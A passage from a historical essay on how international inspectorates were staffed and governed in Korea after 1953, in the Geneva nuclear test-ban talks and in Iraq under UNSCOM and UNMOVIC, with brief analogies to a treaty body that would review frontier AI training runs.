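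In a debate recorded in the United Nations' *The Korean question* (1955), an American delegate also said that aerial photographs taken on the day of the armistice showed every airfield in North Korea out of action. If he was right, any jets based there later had flown in from abroad. The Polish delegate replied, correctly, that no inspection had confirmed the charge, but the inspectors could hardly have confirmed it without logbooks.

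The same debate covered a second attempt, in February 1955, when the Command asked for three teams to inspect airfields in six areas of North Korea. The American delegate said that the Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the teams for a week, during which American radar tracked most of the jets leaving. When the teams arrived, they could get within fifteen meters of only three aircraft, and their hosts again withheld the records of aircraft movements. The Swiss and Swedish members reported that they could not reach a convincing judgment, while the Polish delegate claimed that the teams had cleared the North. The radar evidence came from one of the warring sides, but the Swiss and Swedish inspectors reported the limits on access.

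### Whom the members served

American officials accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of obstructing inspections and of spying in the South. Records in the Czech archive largely confirm the obstruction. Smetánka found records of about fifty secret meetings between September 1953 and June 1954, and estimates that there were about a hundred in the commission's first year, or two a week. At a typical meeting, a Chinese officer explained the situation, outlined a strategy and told the Polish and Czechoslovak delegates what line to take at the next session. In March 1954 the participants agreed that the commission had to become "a fighting instrument against the enemy".

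The evidence for the spying charge is weaker. James Lee, a former adviser to the United Nations Command whom Jonsson cites, wrote that the two delegations often collected intelligence in South Korea, which was not part of their job. They had opportunities to do so, since Tomek writes that Czechoslovak inspectors met American soldiers daily and could visit their bases. A Polish interpreter fled to the Americans in September 1953, but Jonsson does not describe what he told them. Tomek cites a directive that gave the Czechoslovak delegation an intelligence function, but it dates from 1974, so it is poor evidence for the 1950s. The minutes that Smetánka quotes document a different leak, in which members of the commission shared the commission's business with the side under inspection.

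A Czechoslovak inspector could not easily have told a Swedish colleague the truth, because he would have had to consider the possible consequences. In late 1953 a Czechoslovak lieutenant colonel who had taken part in the Uiju inspection, and in the secret meetings before it, attempted suicide after distressing news about his fiancée. American medical staff treated him. A Czechoslovak report of December 1 records that the Chinese feared he would talk and recommended moving him, even if he did not survive the journey, or silencing him by other means.

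The four delegations later agreed more often, but the commission did not become more effective. In April 1954, the Swiss and Swedish governments announced that they might leave. That August, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned the Polish and Czechoslovak delegates to Beijing and told them to keep the commission alive, so that the Americans would take the blame if it collapsed. He also told them to keep the Swedes and Swiss busy and make their life in the North more pleasant. In September, all four delegations signed their first joint report on troops and equipment. In 1955, nine months after the inspectors had failed to see the airfield records, the Polish delegate to the United Nations cited such unanimous reports as proof that the commission worked.

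The Swiss and Swedes began dealing with the Americans before the armistice. When the American commander invited the states his side had nominated to preparatory talks in April 1952, the Swiss foreign ministry declined to send a staff officer because it feared appearing to make arrangements with one warring side. It sent its military attaché in Washington instead. A Swiss advance party also met the Command's staff in Tokyo in the summer of 1953. Such meetings were necessary because the inspectors would depend on American transport and supplies. They also created opportunities to share confidential findings, but they are not evidence that anyone did so.

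Alex Švamberk, a Czech writer on the war, argues that the Swiss and Swedes stood up for the Americans much as the Poles and Czechoslovaks did for the North. Smetánka replies that the Czech foreign ministry's files show this is definitely wrong. Those files are excellent evidence about the Czechoslovak delegation, but not about what the Swiss or Swedes told Washington.

Their public conduct was mixed. In May 1954 they rejected a Polish report that accused the United Nations Command of reinforcing its troops, calling the charge a product of the imagination. They had better grounds for clearing the Command than for clearing the North, since they had seen the Command's documents. But they also resisted pressure from Washington to leave the commission. Zala and colleagues explain that Switzerland disliked the expense and doubted that the work was useful, but stayed partly to prove its independence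 from the United States.

### The end of the inspections and the arms limits

On January 31, 1955, the commander of the United Nations Command proposed that Washington abolish the commission and cancel the limits on troops and weapons. He argued that the North was rearming unseen while the South's equipment grew obsolete. The American defense department thought it unwise to do this unilaterally, partly because the North's violations were hard to prove. The inspectors' failure therefore both hid the violations and delayed the American response.

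In the South, the Polish and Czechoslovak members also faced hostile crowds. In November 1954 a senior South Korean military police officer gave them a week to leave the country peacefully. They stayed under American protection, and the Command began moving inspection teams by helicopter. The American delegate at the United Nations called this a safety measure. The Polish delegate complained that inspectors had to look at airfields from blacked-out helicopters several hundred feet up.

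On May 31, 1956, the Command announced that it was suspending the commission's inspections in the South. It blamed North Korean violations and Polish and Czechoslovak obstruction, and did not mention its own restrictions. By then, only three ports on each side still had teams. All four members of the commission agreed to a temporary withdrawal, and the teams returned to Panmunjom between June 9 and 12. They never went back to the ports. The Swiss delegation shrank from 96 people to 14 and spent its time analyzing the reports the two sides chose to send.

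A year later, on June 21, 1957, the Command also suspended the ban on new weapons, five weeks after the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that the United States would bring atomic warheads to South Korea. Jonsson points out that the armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement, so the suspension of inspections had already broken it. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Efforts to Secure the Withdrawal of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission*, a chapter of its published documents from 1956, covers advanced weapons for Korea under the same heading as the campaign against the commission. Whatever the inspectors' performance, Washington had a reason to want them gone, because any who remained in southern ports would have had to report the new weapons as a violation.

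The Polish and Czechoslovak members called on the commission to condemn the 1957 decision. The Swedish and Swiss members answered that the matter lay outside the commission's mandate. This even split prevented a formal finding against the United States, as an earlier one had protected North Korea at Uiju.

### Votes, access and loyalties

Three faults contributed to the failure, and each would have required a different rule change to correct. The simplest was the even number of votes. Each side had two members and nobody could break a tie, so either pair could stop an inspection. Between November 1953 and January 1954, the Command asked four times for an investigation into claims that the North was keeping South Korean prisoners in its army, and the Polish and Czechoslovak members blocked every request. The American delegate at the United Nations called the arrangement a "built-in veto".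 The Polish delegate defended it, saying that only equal treatment of the two sides could guarantee objectivity.

Equal numbers also made it harder for the Swiss to stay neutral. If they abstained, the Poles and Czechoslovaks outvoted the Swedes two to one. The Swiss therefore felt obliged to vote with Sweden even when they would have preferred to abstain, which made them look like one side's advocates. The two warring sides avoided ties in a separate commission on prisoners of war by adding India as chair to the same four states. Negotiators in Geneva later tried fixed shares, with one third for neutrals.

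A fifth vote would have sent out more teams, but it would not have given them more access when they arrived. Inspections were approved at Uiju in 1953 and at the airfields in 1955, yet the inspectors still did not see the records. Internal reports complained that North Korea gave even the friendly Czechoslovak delegation false information and too little help, according to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*. In February 1954 the Chinese and North Korean officers told the delegates that imports of industrial plant were a state secret because the factories served national defense. The officers would presumably have hidden these imports from inspectors of any nationality.

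The members' loyalties made both problems worse. The two-against-two rule would have mattered much less if each member had judged requests on the evidence, since one Polish or Czechoslovak vote could have sent a team. Loyalty also lowered the risk of denying access. A host that withholds logbooks from four independent inspectors can expect all four to report it, but at Uiju two of the four inspectors offered to sign a report in the host's favor.

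Limited access was probably the most basic of the three faults, because even an impartial commission with an odd number of votes would have needed the logbooks. But nomination by the two sides made the worst outcome more likely, because it gave North Korea and China a reason to choose governments that would help with concealment and left the United Nations Command no way to object to an individual delegate who did so.

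A body that approved AI training could avoid part of this problem. When the Korean commission deadlocked, the aircraft stayed where they were, so obstruction favored the side with something to hide. Under the MIRI draft treaty, which requires two signatures, a deadlock would instead stop the training run. But inspectors who take orders from a rival government could refuse to sign to hold up a competitor.

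Korea is a much weaker guide to whether neutral states could find reviewers with the necessary skills. The Swiss struggled to recruit staff officers, but mainly because private employers could not spare them for six months. Tomek doubts the professional competence of the Czechoslovak delegation's leaders, few of whom spoke a foreign language other than Russian adequately, but none of the disputes required a technical judgment that only a few people in the world could make. Counting troops and aircraft required patience, an interpreter and access. An ordinary air force officer could have read the Uiju logbooks to find when each aircraft arrived. By contrast, a reviewer who receives the complete code and test results of a frontier training run may still fail to see what is wrong with it.

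## The Geneva test-ban talks, 1958–1962: fixed shares for rivals and neutrals

On October 31, 1958, two years after the Korean inspections ended, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on a treaty to ban nuclear tests. The treaty would have created an inspectorate of about 10,000 people, and the three governments argued for three years over where they should come from. In Korea, each side had nominated half of the inspectors. The Geneva negotiators instead tried fixed shares for each rival and for other countries. Because they never agreed on a treaty and the inspectorate never opened a post, the talks show what rivals would accept on paper but not how a mixed staff would have performed.

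### What the inspectors had to detect

Western and Soviet-bloc scientists drew up the technical plan in Geneva in the summer of 1958. They recommended 160 to 170 control posts around the world, each with about 30 staff, and about ten ships. Explosions in the air were fairly easy to detect because they spread radioactive debris. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometers apart could detect a one-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) by collecting fallout 5 to 20 days later.

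Underground explosions were much harder to identify, because the seismographs that record them also record earthquakes. The most useful clue was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the ground should first move upward at every post. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground first rises in some places and drops in others. If the signal was too weak to show which had happened, someone had to visit the site.

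Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966) reconstructs the talks from conference records and interviews with participants. They report that the scientists expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that the posts could not distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. In January 1959 the American delegation told the conference that new tests had raised the estimate at least tenfold. More unexplained events meant more requests to visit Soviet territory, so the nationality of the people who recorded and investigated those events mattered more.

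### From host-state staff to thirds

In December 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that up to 30 citizens of the host state run each post. One or two controllers from the other side would seal the instruments, watch the removal of data and countersign reports. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, described this as mutual checking, in which each side would control the other.

The Western powers objected that a state would largely be inspecting itself. They did not trust a post's staff to put the inspectorate before their own government if the post picked up a suspicious signal. Their own plan gave each post 32 specialists, none from the host state. Communications and support staff would bring each post to 61 people and the total to about 10,000, more than twice the staff of the United Nations Secretariat. The Soviet Union replied that an international staff would probably be Western, since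 Westerners predominated in the secretariats of the main international organizations.

Both sides then made concessions. By March 1959 the Soviet Union would accept four or five foreign controllers per post, and in May the Western powers agreed to a limited number of host-state specialists. In February 1959 the British government had told Parliament that its proposals allowed a considerable proportion of neutral nationals, while the Soviet plan excluded them altogether (Hansard, 1959). That was a slight exaggeration, since under the Soviet plan neutral states would have run the posts on their own territory.

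The one-third formula was a Western idea. *Deadlock at Geneva*, a newspaper report from February 1959, describes a Western plan for control posts in countries without nuclear weapons. One third of the staff would be American or British, one third Soviet and one third neutral. The Western powers also suggested thirds for the headquarters, and in mid-July they extended the formula to every control post. In the July version, the last third would come from other treaty members, which could include allies of either side.

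On December 14, 1959, the Soviet Union accepted the principle of thirds on condition that the two sides agreed on how to fill the last third. It wanted to divide that third equally among Western allies, Soviet allies and neutral states. Neutrals would then have had one ninth of the specialists, or three or four people at a post of 32.

A later Western plan included 19 posts in the Soviet Union, according to Time. The table uses that number to estimate how many foreign specialists each proposal would have brought into the country.

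| Date | Proposed by | Staffing of each post | Foreign specialists at 19 Soviet posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1958 | Western powers | 32 specialists, none from the host state | 608 |
| December 1958 | Soviet Union | Up to 30 from the host state, plus one or two foreign controllers | 19–38 |
| By March 1959 | Soviet Union | Host-state staff, plus four or five foreign controllers | 76–95 |
| July 1959 | Western powers | One third Soviet, one third American and British, one third from other countries | about 405 |
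| December 1959 | Soviet Union | The same thirds, with the last third divided equally among Western allies, Soviet allies and neutrals | about 405, including some 68 from Soviet allies |

In one year, the Soviet Union went from accepting a few dozen foreigners to accepting about 400 in principle. The dispute over the last third concerned only about ten people at each post, but they could have given one side a majority. Tsarapkin feared that the inspectorate's chief executive, the Administrator, would recruit all of them from Western states. The Western powers answered that some countries did not fit any of the three groups and that alliances could change. In June 1960 Britain proposed requiring that appointments to the last third balance the two sides' interests. The Soviet Union still wanted fixed numbers, and the two sides never settled the point. The Soviet Union also insisted that a citizen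 of the host state head each post, which the Western powers refused to accept.

The need for so many foreigners depended partly on whether instruments could be made tamperproof. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, argued that only an international staff could guarantee honest readings. Meanwhile, an American scientific panel was recommending large numbers of unmanned stations, and Tsarapkin exploited the contradiction.

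### Inspection teams and objections to individuals

Teams visiting suspicious sites would need more access than the staff of a fixed post, and the two sides never agreed on who should serve on these teams. The Soviet Union first proposed host-state teams with one or two controllers from the other side, and later offered teams that were half Soviet and half American and British. The Western powers wanted no host-state members, and in May 1960 they suggested that Westerners inspect the Soviet Union and Soviet citizens inspect the West, with host-state observers present. Neither this plan nor the later Soviet offer reserved places for neutrals.

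The United States offered neutrals a much larger role on August 30, 1961. Half of each team inspecting a nuclear power could come from uncommitted states, while the other half and the leader would come from the rival side. The delegates never discussed the offer, because that evening the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests.

The two sides did agree on how a host state could object to individuals. An annex they adopted in October 1960 required the Administrator to tell a state in advance whom he planned to send, and gave the state an "opportunity to comment". All three powers said they should not use this right often. If a state believed an inspector had abused his privileges, it could require the Administrator to replace him at once. The annex gave no general right to refuse a nationality. Such a right would have been hard to reconcile with shares reserved for rivals.

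It also protected inspectors from arrest while they worked at a post or on an inspection. An inspector working in his own country would have had less protection, but his government could not have prosecuted him for his official acts. Jacobson and Stein think this immunity should have continued after he left the job, although the text was unclear.

### The three-member directorate

Most staffing decisions would have gone through the Administrator. The Soviet Union originally wanted no Administrator but had accepted one by March 1959. Under a later understanding, he would probably come from an uncommitted country. In July 1960 the three powers agreed to give him five deputies: two from each side and a first deputy from an uncommitted country.

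On March 21, 1961, Tsarapkin withdrew Soviet support for a single Administrator and proposed a three-member council instead, with one member each from the Soviet bloc, the Western bloc and the neutral states. When Western delegates asked whether the council would vote, he said only that its members would "act in agreement". Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev defended the idea to President John F. Kennedy in Vienna that June, arguing that no person could be neutral. He called the demand basic and not negotiable, according to Time's *Russia*, and traced it to the Congo crisis, in which he believed United Nations Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had worked against Soviet interests.

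The Western powers replied that three directors who had to agree could not run an inspectorate, and that accepting this arrangement in Geneva would encourage the Soviet Union to demand it at the United Nations. Time summed up the objection as a Soviet veto at every step. If no person can be neutral, as Khrushchev argued, the third director can't be neutral either. Requiring unanimity would protect the Soviet Union from that director's bias, but a two-member council with a veto for each side would do so just as well.

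The Soviet Union may have had other reasons for the proposal. The American delegation reported in April 1961 that Soviet negotiators had not moved on even the smallest point since March, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Jacobson and Stein reason that preparations for that autumn's tests must already have been well advanced, so the demand could have been a way to block the talks. But they point out that the Soviet Union had distrusted a single executive from the start. The evidence doesn't settle which motive mattered more.

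Soviet negotiators were more flexible about the Control Commission, the body of states that would supervise the Administrator. Both sides had wanted seven members. The Western powers proposed three from their side, two from the Soviet side and two neutrals, while the Soviet Union proposed three from each side and one neutral. The Western delegates thought the Soviet proposal put too much pressure on the one neutral state, which would decide every vote that split the blocs. In 1961 they proposed four from each side and three neutrals, and Tsarapkin accepted on April 7. A majority would have required six votes, so either side would have needed two of the three neutrals. The odd number of members would have avoided the deadlock that an even number had caused in Korea, except on matters that required the consent of all three nuclear powers, such as the appointment of the Administrator.

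The United States also tried to meet the Soviet objection to a single executive by offering, on August 30, 1961, to let any seven of the commission's eleven members dismiss the executive. The Soviet side would have needed the votes of all three neutrals, or some Western votes. The Soviet Union did not accept this offer either. In November it proposed a treaty with no international inspectorate, under which each state would rely on its own instruments. The conference ended on January 29, 1962.

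### The eight-nation memorandum

The talks resumed that spring in a larger body, the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which included eight non-aligned states: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic. On April 16, 1962, the eight submitted a joint memorandum proposing a different division of work. States would run the observation posts on their own territory and send the data to an international commission. A small number of "highly qualified scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries" on the commission would analyze the data and consult governments about suspicious events.

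Both sides said they welcomed the memorandum, but within days they gave incompatible accounts of it. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Tenth Meeting* (1962) covers a session of the three nuclear powers on April 24. The British delegate, Joseph Godber, said the memorandum contained three principles: an international network of posts, an international body and international inspection. Tsarapkin accepted the scientific commission, but said the posts would be national and the commission would visit a site when the state concerned invited it.

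The wording supported Tsarapkin on both points, since it referred to national posts and said that states "could invite" the commission. But the eight had also written that the parties should cooperate to clear up doubtful events, and it was unclear what would happen if a state never issued an invitation. An American delegate reminded the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that representatives of the eight had said they were offering ideas to restart the talks, not a complete treaty.

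At a later session recorded by the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Soviet delegate accused the Western powers of turning the memorandum into a plan for compulsory inspection. The American delegation considered "invitational inspection" a misreading. It reported in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* that the Soviets would not discuss the membership of the scientific commission until the United States accepted their reading. It also admitted that a Soviet draft treaty based on the memorandum would put the United States in a difficult position, so both sides had reasons to avoid the details.

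The delegates said little about the commission's membership. Godber wanted to discuss whether it should consist only of scientists, and said that Britain had always wanted government representatives as well. Tsarapkin accepted a commission that might consist entirely of scientists from non-aligned countries, less than a year after Khrushchev had said that no person could be neutral. This was most likely because, as the Soviet Union read the memorandum, the commission could not enter Soviet territory without permission, so its members' possible bias mattered much less than that of an Administrator who would run posts and inspections there.

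Jacobson and Stein conclude that when progress slowed sharply in mid-1960, the main obstacles to a treaty were which small explosions the ban should cover and how many sites inspectors could visit, not the remaining disputes about the inspectorate. By 1962 the Western powers wanted 12 to 20 inspections a year, while the Soviet draft allowed none. In 1963 the three powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left underground tests legal and created no inspectorate, so they no longer had to decide who should staff one.

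### Whether neutral states had the skills

Neutral states could probably have supplied competent staff for the control posts. The Western plan required a good university degree or equivalent training for about a third of the 32 specialists at each post, or about 1,700 people worldwide. The Soviet plan required it for only four or five people per post. If a third of the 1,700 came from other countries, those countries would have had to find about 570. Under the Soviet division, uncommitted states would have had to supply about 190. Neither side seems to have counted how many suitable people those states had.

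The work was at least close to civilian seismology. Earthquakes happen all over the world, so a seismologist could learn to read signals without ever having worked on a bomb. Sweden recorded Gnome, an American underground test in December 1961, although recording an announced explosion is much easier than identifying a secret one. An AI researcher in a country that has never carried out a frontier training run has no equally good way to practice for a frontier review. Seismologists also posed less risk to secrets than reviewers with access to training code, which contains the method itself. Ground movements could reveal that a state had tested a weapon, and roughly how powerful it was, but very little about its design.

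Much of the knowledge needed to identify small underground explosions came from weapons tests. The 1958 scientific conference had no delegation from a neutral state, and even its members had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. Two larger American tests that October, Logan and Blanca, led American scientists to lower their estimate of Rainier's seismic magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Earthquakes are several times as common at the lower magnitude, which made explosions of Rainier's size much harder to distinguish from them.

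American scientists then worked out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. A neutral seismologist might have read a clear signal as well as anyone, but would have been less likely to think of hiding an explosion this way. A neutral commission would also have relied on the nuclear powers for most of the explosion data it needed to check its methods.

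## Iraq, 1991–2003: weapons experts lent by interested governments

No inspector ever worked under the Geneva plans, but in 1991 the United Nations had to staff an inspectorate within weeks, after an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Security Council Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range over 150 kilometers. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took charge of everything except the nuclear program, which went to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Neither organization employed many people who could recognize a hidden weapons program, so both borrowed experts from governments. Some of those governments had just fought Iraq, and one of them, the United States, later tried to overthrow Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein.

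States under ordinary IAEA inspection may turn down individual inspectors, but the ceasefire gave Iraq no say over who came.

### Why the inspectors were borrowed

The IAEA's regular inspectors measure how much uranium and plutonium a state has and compare the result with what it declared. They don't learn from this work what a bomb design looks like, or which machine tools a state needs to build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, recalls that the agency had very little expertise in weapon design and no centrifuge specialists. Its Action Team for Iraq started with three senior professionals and two clerical staff under an Italian official, Maurizio Zifferero, according to Thorne (1992).

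IAEA staff therefore traced the nuclear material, while experts from the laboratories, armed forces and intelligence services of a few countries looked for weapons work and enrichment plants. Nearly all the Americans came from the intelligence offices of the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. The most important centrifuge inspectors came from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, the partners in the enrichment company Urenco. From 1992 to 2004, one of the Action Team's two deputy leaders was always on loan from an American national laboratory. Kelley, a weapons engineer from Los Alamos, was the first of them, so he had reason to think well of lent experts, though he also complains that Washington was heavy-handed.

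The United States had offered much more. Its Nuclear Emergency Search Team had several hundred specialists on call, with their own helicopters and airplanes. Kelley explains that the team was not sent partly because it would have overwhelmed the operation, and partly because nobody would have believed an all-American team from the country that had led the war.

UNSCOM similarly depended on governments. According to the United Nations, it spent about $25 million to $30 million a year in cash and received aircraft, equipment and expert staff worth about twice as much. Lending governments therefore covered roughly two thirds of the total cost. More than 1,000 people from over 40 countries served on its inspection teams. UNSCOM chose them for their technical skills and tried to draw on as many countries as the available expertise allowed. But Richard Clarke, an American official who helped plan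 the commission, wrote in a memoir quoted by SourceWatch that he had planned for expert staff from the United States and Britain.

### What the lent experts found

Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only activities that the IAEA already knew about. Within weeks the inspectors had found secret facilities and tonnes of undeclared nuclear material. The United States had already known about some of this. American aircraft had bombed a fertilizer plant at Al Qaim on the third night of the war because the United States knew, as the IAEA did not, that the plant also produced refined uranium ore.

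The centrifuge specialists had followed Iraq's purchases in Europe for years. Kelley says they arrived looking for the serial numbers of machines that suppliers had delivered. An inspector without that knowledge would probably have seen an ordinary machine shop.

The most valuable find came in September 1991, when the Action Team raided two office buildings that American intelligence had identified. About 90 percent of the raiders were American, and many read Arabic. They started before dawn and had to decide quickly which of thousands of pages to take. Iraq made them give up the papers from the first building. The next day they refused to surrender the papers from the second, and Iraqi forces held the team in a parking lot for several days. But a searcher had already recognized two progress reports on the nuclear weapons program, and the team got them out of the country. The reports guided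 inspections for years.

It is hard to say how much of this success came from expertise. The raiders also had an address from American intelligence and an unusually strong legal right to enter. A mixed team of Arabic readers with the same address might have found the same reports if one of them knew which papers mattered. The IAEA's own staff found and measured much of the undeclared material. Another large batch of papers came to light in 1995 because Hussein Kamel, who had led the weapons program, defected to Jordan and Iraq decided to stop withholding them. Kelley's evidence also covers only the nuclear inspections, so it cannot show how much lent experts helped to find chemical or biological weapons.

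Specialists could also clear a suspicious site. When rumors spread that the Badush Dam near Mosul concealed a nuclear project, an engineer from the US Bureau of Reclamation, which builds dams, examined it and found nothing wrong. French military divers searched the Tigris for the cooling pipes of a supposed underground reactor and found none. But the experts also made the mistake of destroying centrifuge parts before anyone had studied how Iraq's designs had developed, because they feared that the inspections would soon end.

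### How many inspectors were American

By 1997 the inspectors' nationality had become a public dispute, and each side chose the figures that suited it. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told reporters that Americans dominated the mission (IPS, *IRAQ-UN*, 1997). UNSCOM's Australian chairman, Richard Butler, gave much lower figures in a press briefing (United Nations, 1997) and again two weeks later (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Collapse of Iraq-UNSCOM Relations*, 1997). His American deputy, Charles Duelfer, and a UN spokesman, Fred Eckhard, gave other figures.

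| Source of the figure | People counted | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Aziz | UNSCOM officers in 1996 | 44% |
| Aziz | UNSCOM workers in 1997, up to November | 32% |
| Duelfer | Technical experts on short contracts | At most 20% |
| Butler, November 1997 | Experts from all 35 contributing countries | 14% |
| Butler, October 1997 | Staff in Baghdad | 10 of 100 |
| Eckhard, November 1997 | Staff in Baghdad | 6 of about 100 |

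These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they include both the people who ran inspections and those who flew the helicopters. Chile supplied the largest contingent, 22 percent in Butler's November figures, because Chileans operated the helicopters. Excluding the Chileans, the American share rises from 14 percent to 18 percent, and the Americans and British together make up about a third. None of the figures gives a separate count of the people who led teams, chose sites or wrote reports, although Iraq's complaint was mainly about those people.

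### The expulsion of November 1997

On October 23, 1997, the Security Council threatened to ban foreign travel by Iraqi officials who obstructed inspections. China, France and Russia, three of its five permanent members, abstained. Six days later Aziz told Butler that no American could take part in UNSCOM's work in Iraq, and gave those already there a week to leave.

Butler suspended field work at once. He said that no country had the right to dictate the nationality of the staff, and asked whether the British would be next. When a reporter asked whether it would be worse to lose the inspections or the American inspectors, Butler would not choose.

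Butler tried to resume inspections on November 3 with Americans on the teams. Iraq blocked them seven days in a row and moved equipment out of sight of UNSCOM's cameras. On November 13, a day after the Security Council unanimously imposed the travel ban, Iraq ordered the six remaining Americans to leave by road. Butler then withdrew everyone except a small office staff. China and Russia reportedly objected, and he answered that staying without the Americans "would simply have completed Saddam Hussein's policy for him". President Bill Clinton reported that Iraq kept Americans out for three weeks in all, and the crisis ended mainly through Russian diplomacy.

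The six people Iraq expelled were about 6 percent of the staff in Baghdad, but their expulsion stopped all the inspections. Continuing without them would have kept most of the expertise in the country, but it would have let Iraq choose its inspectors. Either way, Iraq gained something by objecting. A review body for AI would need to decide in advance whether to continue when a host state excludes one nationality, because whoever decides during the crisis will be under pressure from both sides.

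### Scott Ritter's team

The next dispute concerned one team, led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer who arrived in January 1998 with 15 visiting inspectors. On January 12, the team inspected seven sites, including a military hospital, Abu Ghraib prison and the headquarters of one of Iraq's security services. That evening Iraq barred the team from further work. Iraq said the team consisted of nine Americans, five Britons, one Russian and one Australian, and that it could not continue until the permanent members of the Security Council took part equally.

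Butler replied that the whole team had 44 members from 17 countries (United Nations, 1998). His count included inspectors and support staff already based in Baghdad. Iraq's ambassador answered in the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 January 1998 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1998) that such people mostly drove, ran equipment or watched the gates, and neither asked the questions nor wrote the reports. Only four of them had entered the three most sensitive sites: a Jordanian interpreter, an American and two Frenchmen.

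Both counts could be accurate, but Iraq's was probably the better measure of who controlled the inspection, because 14 of the 16 visitors came from two countries. An equal division among the five permanent members would have cut the number of Americans from nine to about three. It would have given most of the places to France, Russia and China, which wanted a softer line on Iraq, and none to neutral states.

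Iraq's motives were mixed at best. Ritter had told his escorts that he was looking for evidence that Iraq was spying on UNSCOM and had tested chemical and biological agents on prisoners. Iraq insisted that it objected to the team's membership, not the sites, and pointed out that it had let the day's inspections finish. The Security Council called the refusal a clear violation of its resolutions, but had no answer to the complaint that two governments supplied nearly all the team's members.

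### American intelligence and the inspections

Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States. In January 1999, American officials confirmed part of the charge. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) describes what the officials admitted. The forces that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same coded radio channels for both jobs, so Ritter suggested monitoring those channels. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, agreed. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial scanners and recorders around Iraq and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding.

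In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that sent the signals by satellite to the National Security Agency, its eavesdropping service. It allowed only Butler and Duelfer to see the results, and withheld whatever it considered irrelevant to UNSCOM's work, including material that might help to destabilize the Iraqi government. American officials said that this material had been of little use and that they had passed on everything relevant. UNSCOM could not check this, and some of its staff noticed that the Americans returned only partial transcripts, whereas the Israelis had supplied complete ones.

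This admission concerns a joint operation that UNSCOM's leaders knew about, though they lost control of the intelligence it produced. Two days before the admission was published, Butler had said that his staff had "never conducted spying for anybody" (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). He could say so sincerely if he meant that UNSCOM was looking for weapons, but the United States was collecting the same signals for its own purposes.

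There is also good evidence that lent inspectors reported to their own governments. Ekeus recalled that American team leaders had reported directly to Washington during an early inspection in 1991, and said he had stopped it. Kelley cites a *Los Angeles Times* article from that October, headlined "U.N. concedes inspectors relayed Iraqi nuclear data to Washington". Inspectors also stopped in Bahrain for a briefing from Western intelligence officers on the way to Iraq and for a debriefing on the way back. A senior American official confirmed in 1999 that his government questioned its people after they had served.

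The most serious accusation appeared in *The Washington Post* in March 1999. UNSCOM had video cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and from March 1996 a chain of radio relays carried the pictures to Baghdad. According to Gellman (1999), the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in them to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM as an organization did not know about the interception and had no use for the intercepted communications. The CIA reportedly told Duelfer, so that headquarters would not interfere, but did not tell Ekeus or Butler. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American air force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge, and Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

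Gellman relied on unnamed government employees and on documents describing the operation. Ekeus did not believe the story, pointing out that Iraqi technicians often took the relays apart and would have noticed anything odd. But official spokesmen declined to repeat their earlier denials, and the government asked the newspaper to withhold the names of three operatives, which would be a strange request if the story were invented. The story is probably true in outline, but it remains an allegation.

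Ritter made further claims that have less support. He told Vest and Madsen (1999) that after the American takeover only foreigners with American security clearances could operate the listening equipment. He also said that CIA paramilitary officers had served on inspection teams and that one group might have helped organize a coup attempt in June 1996. CBS News noted that he did not prove everything he claimed. He had resigned in anger at Washington, which had cut him off from the intercepted material.

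American officials told Gellman that they had considered how discovery would affect arms control and decided the risk was worth taking. If their account was accurate, the chairman's integrity gave no protection, because he did not know what the technicians lent to him had installed. UNSCOM's last inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them return.

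### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Resolution 1284 required UNMOVIC to hire staff from the widest possible range of countries and treat them as international civil servants. The United Nations (2000) published the commission's organizational plan the following April, and the plan addressed most of the complaints about lent experts.

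The United Nations would pay UNMOVIC's staff and give them UN contracts. Article 100 of the UN Charter would therefore bar them from taking instructions from any government and bar governments from trying to influence them. Specialists on a reserve list would take UNMOVIC's courses in weapons technology, monitoring, safety and Iraqi sensitivities, and would also get UN contracts when called up. The chairman could still accept an expert on a government's payroll, but only in special circumstances and with his express approval.

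Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence, through its chairman or a single office under him, but would get none in return. UNMOVIC could still ask a government to clarify a report and tell it what other information would be of interest. An experienced intelligence officer could learn a good deal from such requests about what the inspectors did not know, so the ban on sharing intelligence could never be complete. Inspectors would also go home remembering what they had learned, which no contract could prevent.

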